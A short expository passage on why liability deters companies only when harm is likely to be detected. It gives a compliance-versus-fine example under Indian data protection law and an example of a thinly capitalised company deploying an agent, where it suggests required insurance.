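Liability deters a company only if it expects someone to discover the harm. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with a company that can either spend 100 million rupees on complying with India's data protection law or risk a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a further 1 billion in lost reputation. Complying is cheaper on average if the chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes is above about 3 percent. Below that, the company saves money on average by ignoring the law, even though the fine is 25 times the cost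 of compliance.

Like Foster and Young's manager, a company can also escape part of the penalty by having too little to lose. Suppose its agent has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but a company with $10 million in assets expects to pay only $500,000. A regulator could require such a company to insure the full loss before it deploys the agent, which would give the insurer its own reason to inspect the agent's positions.
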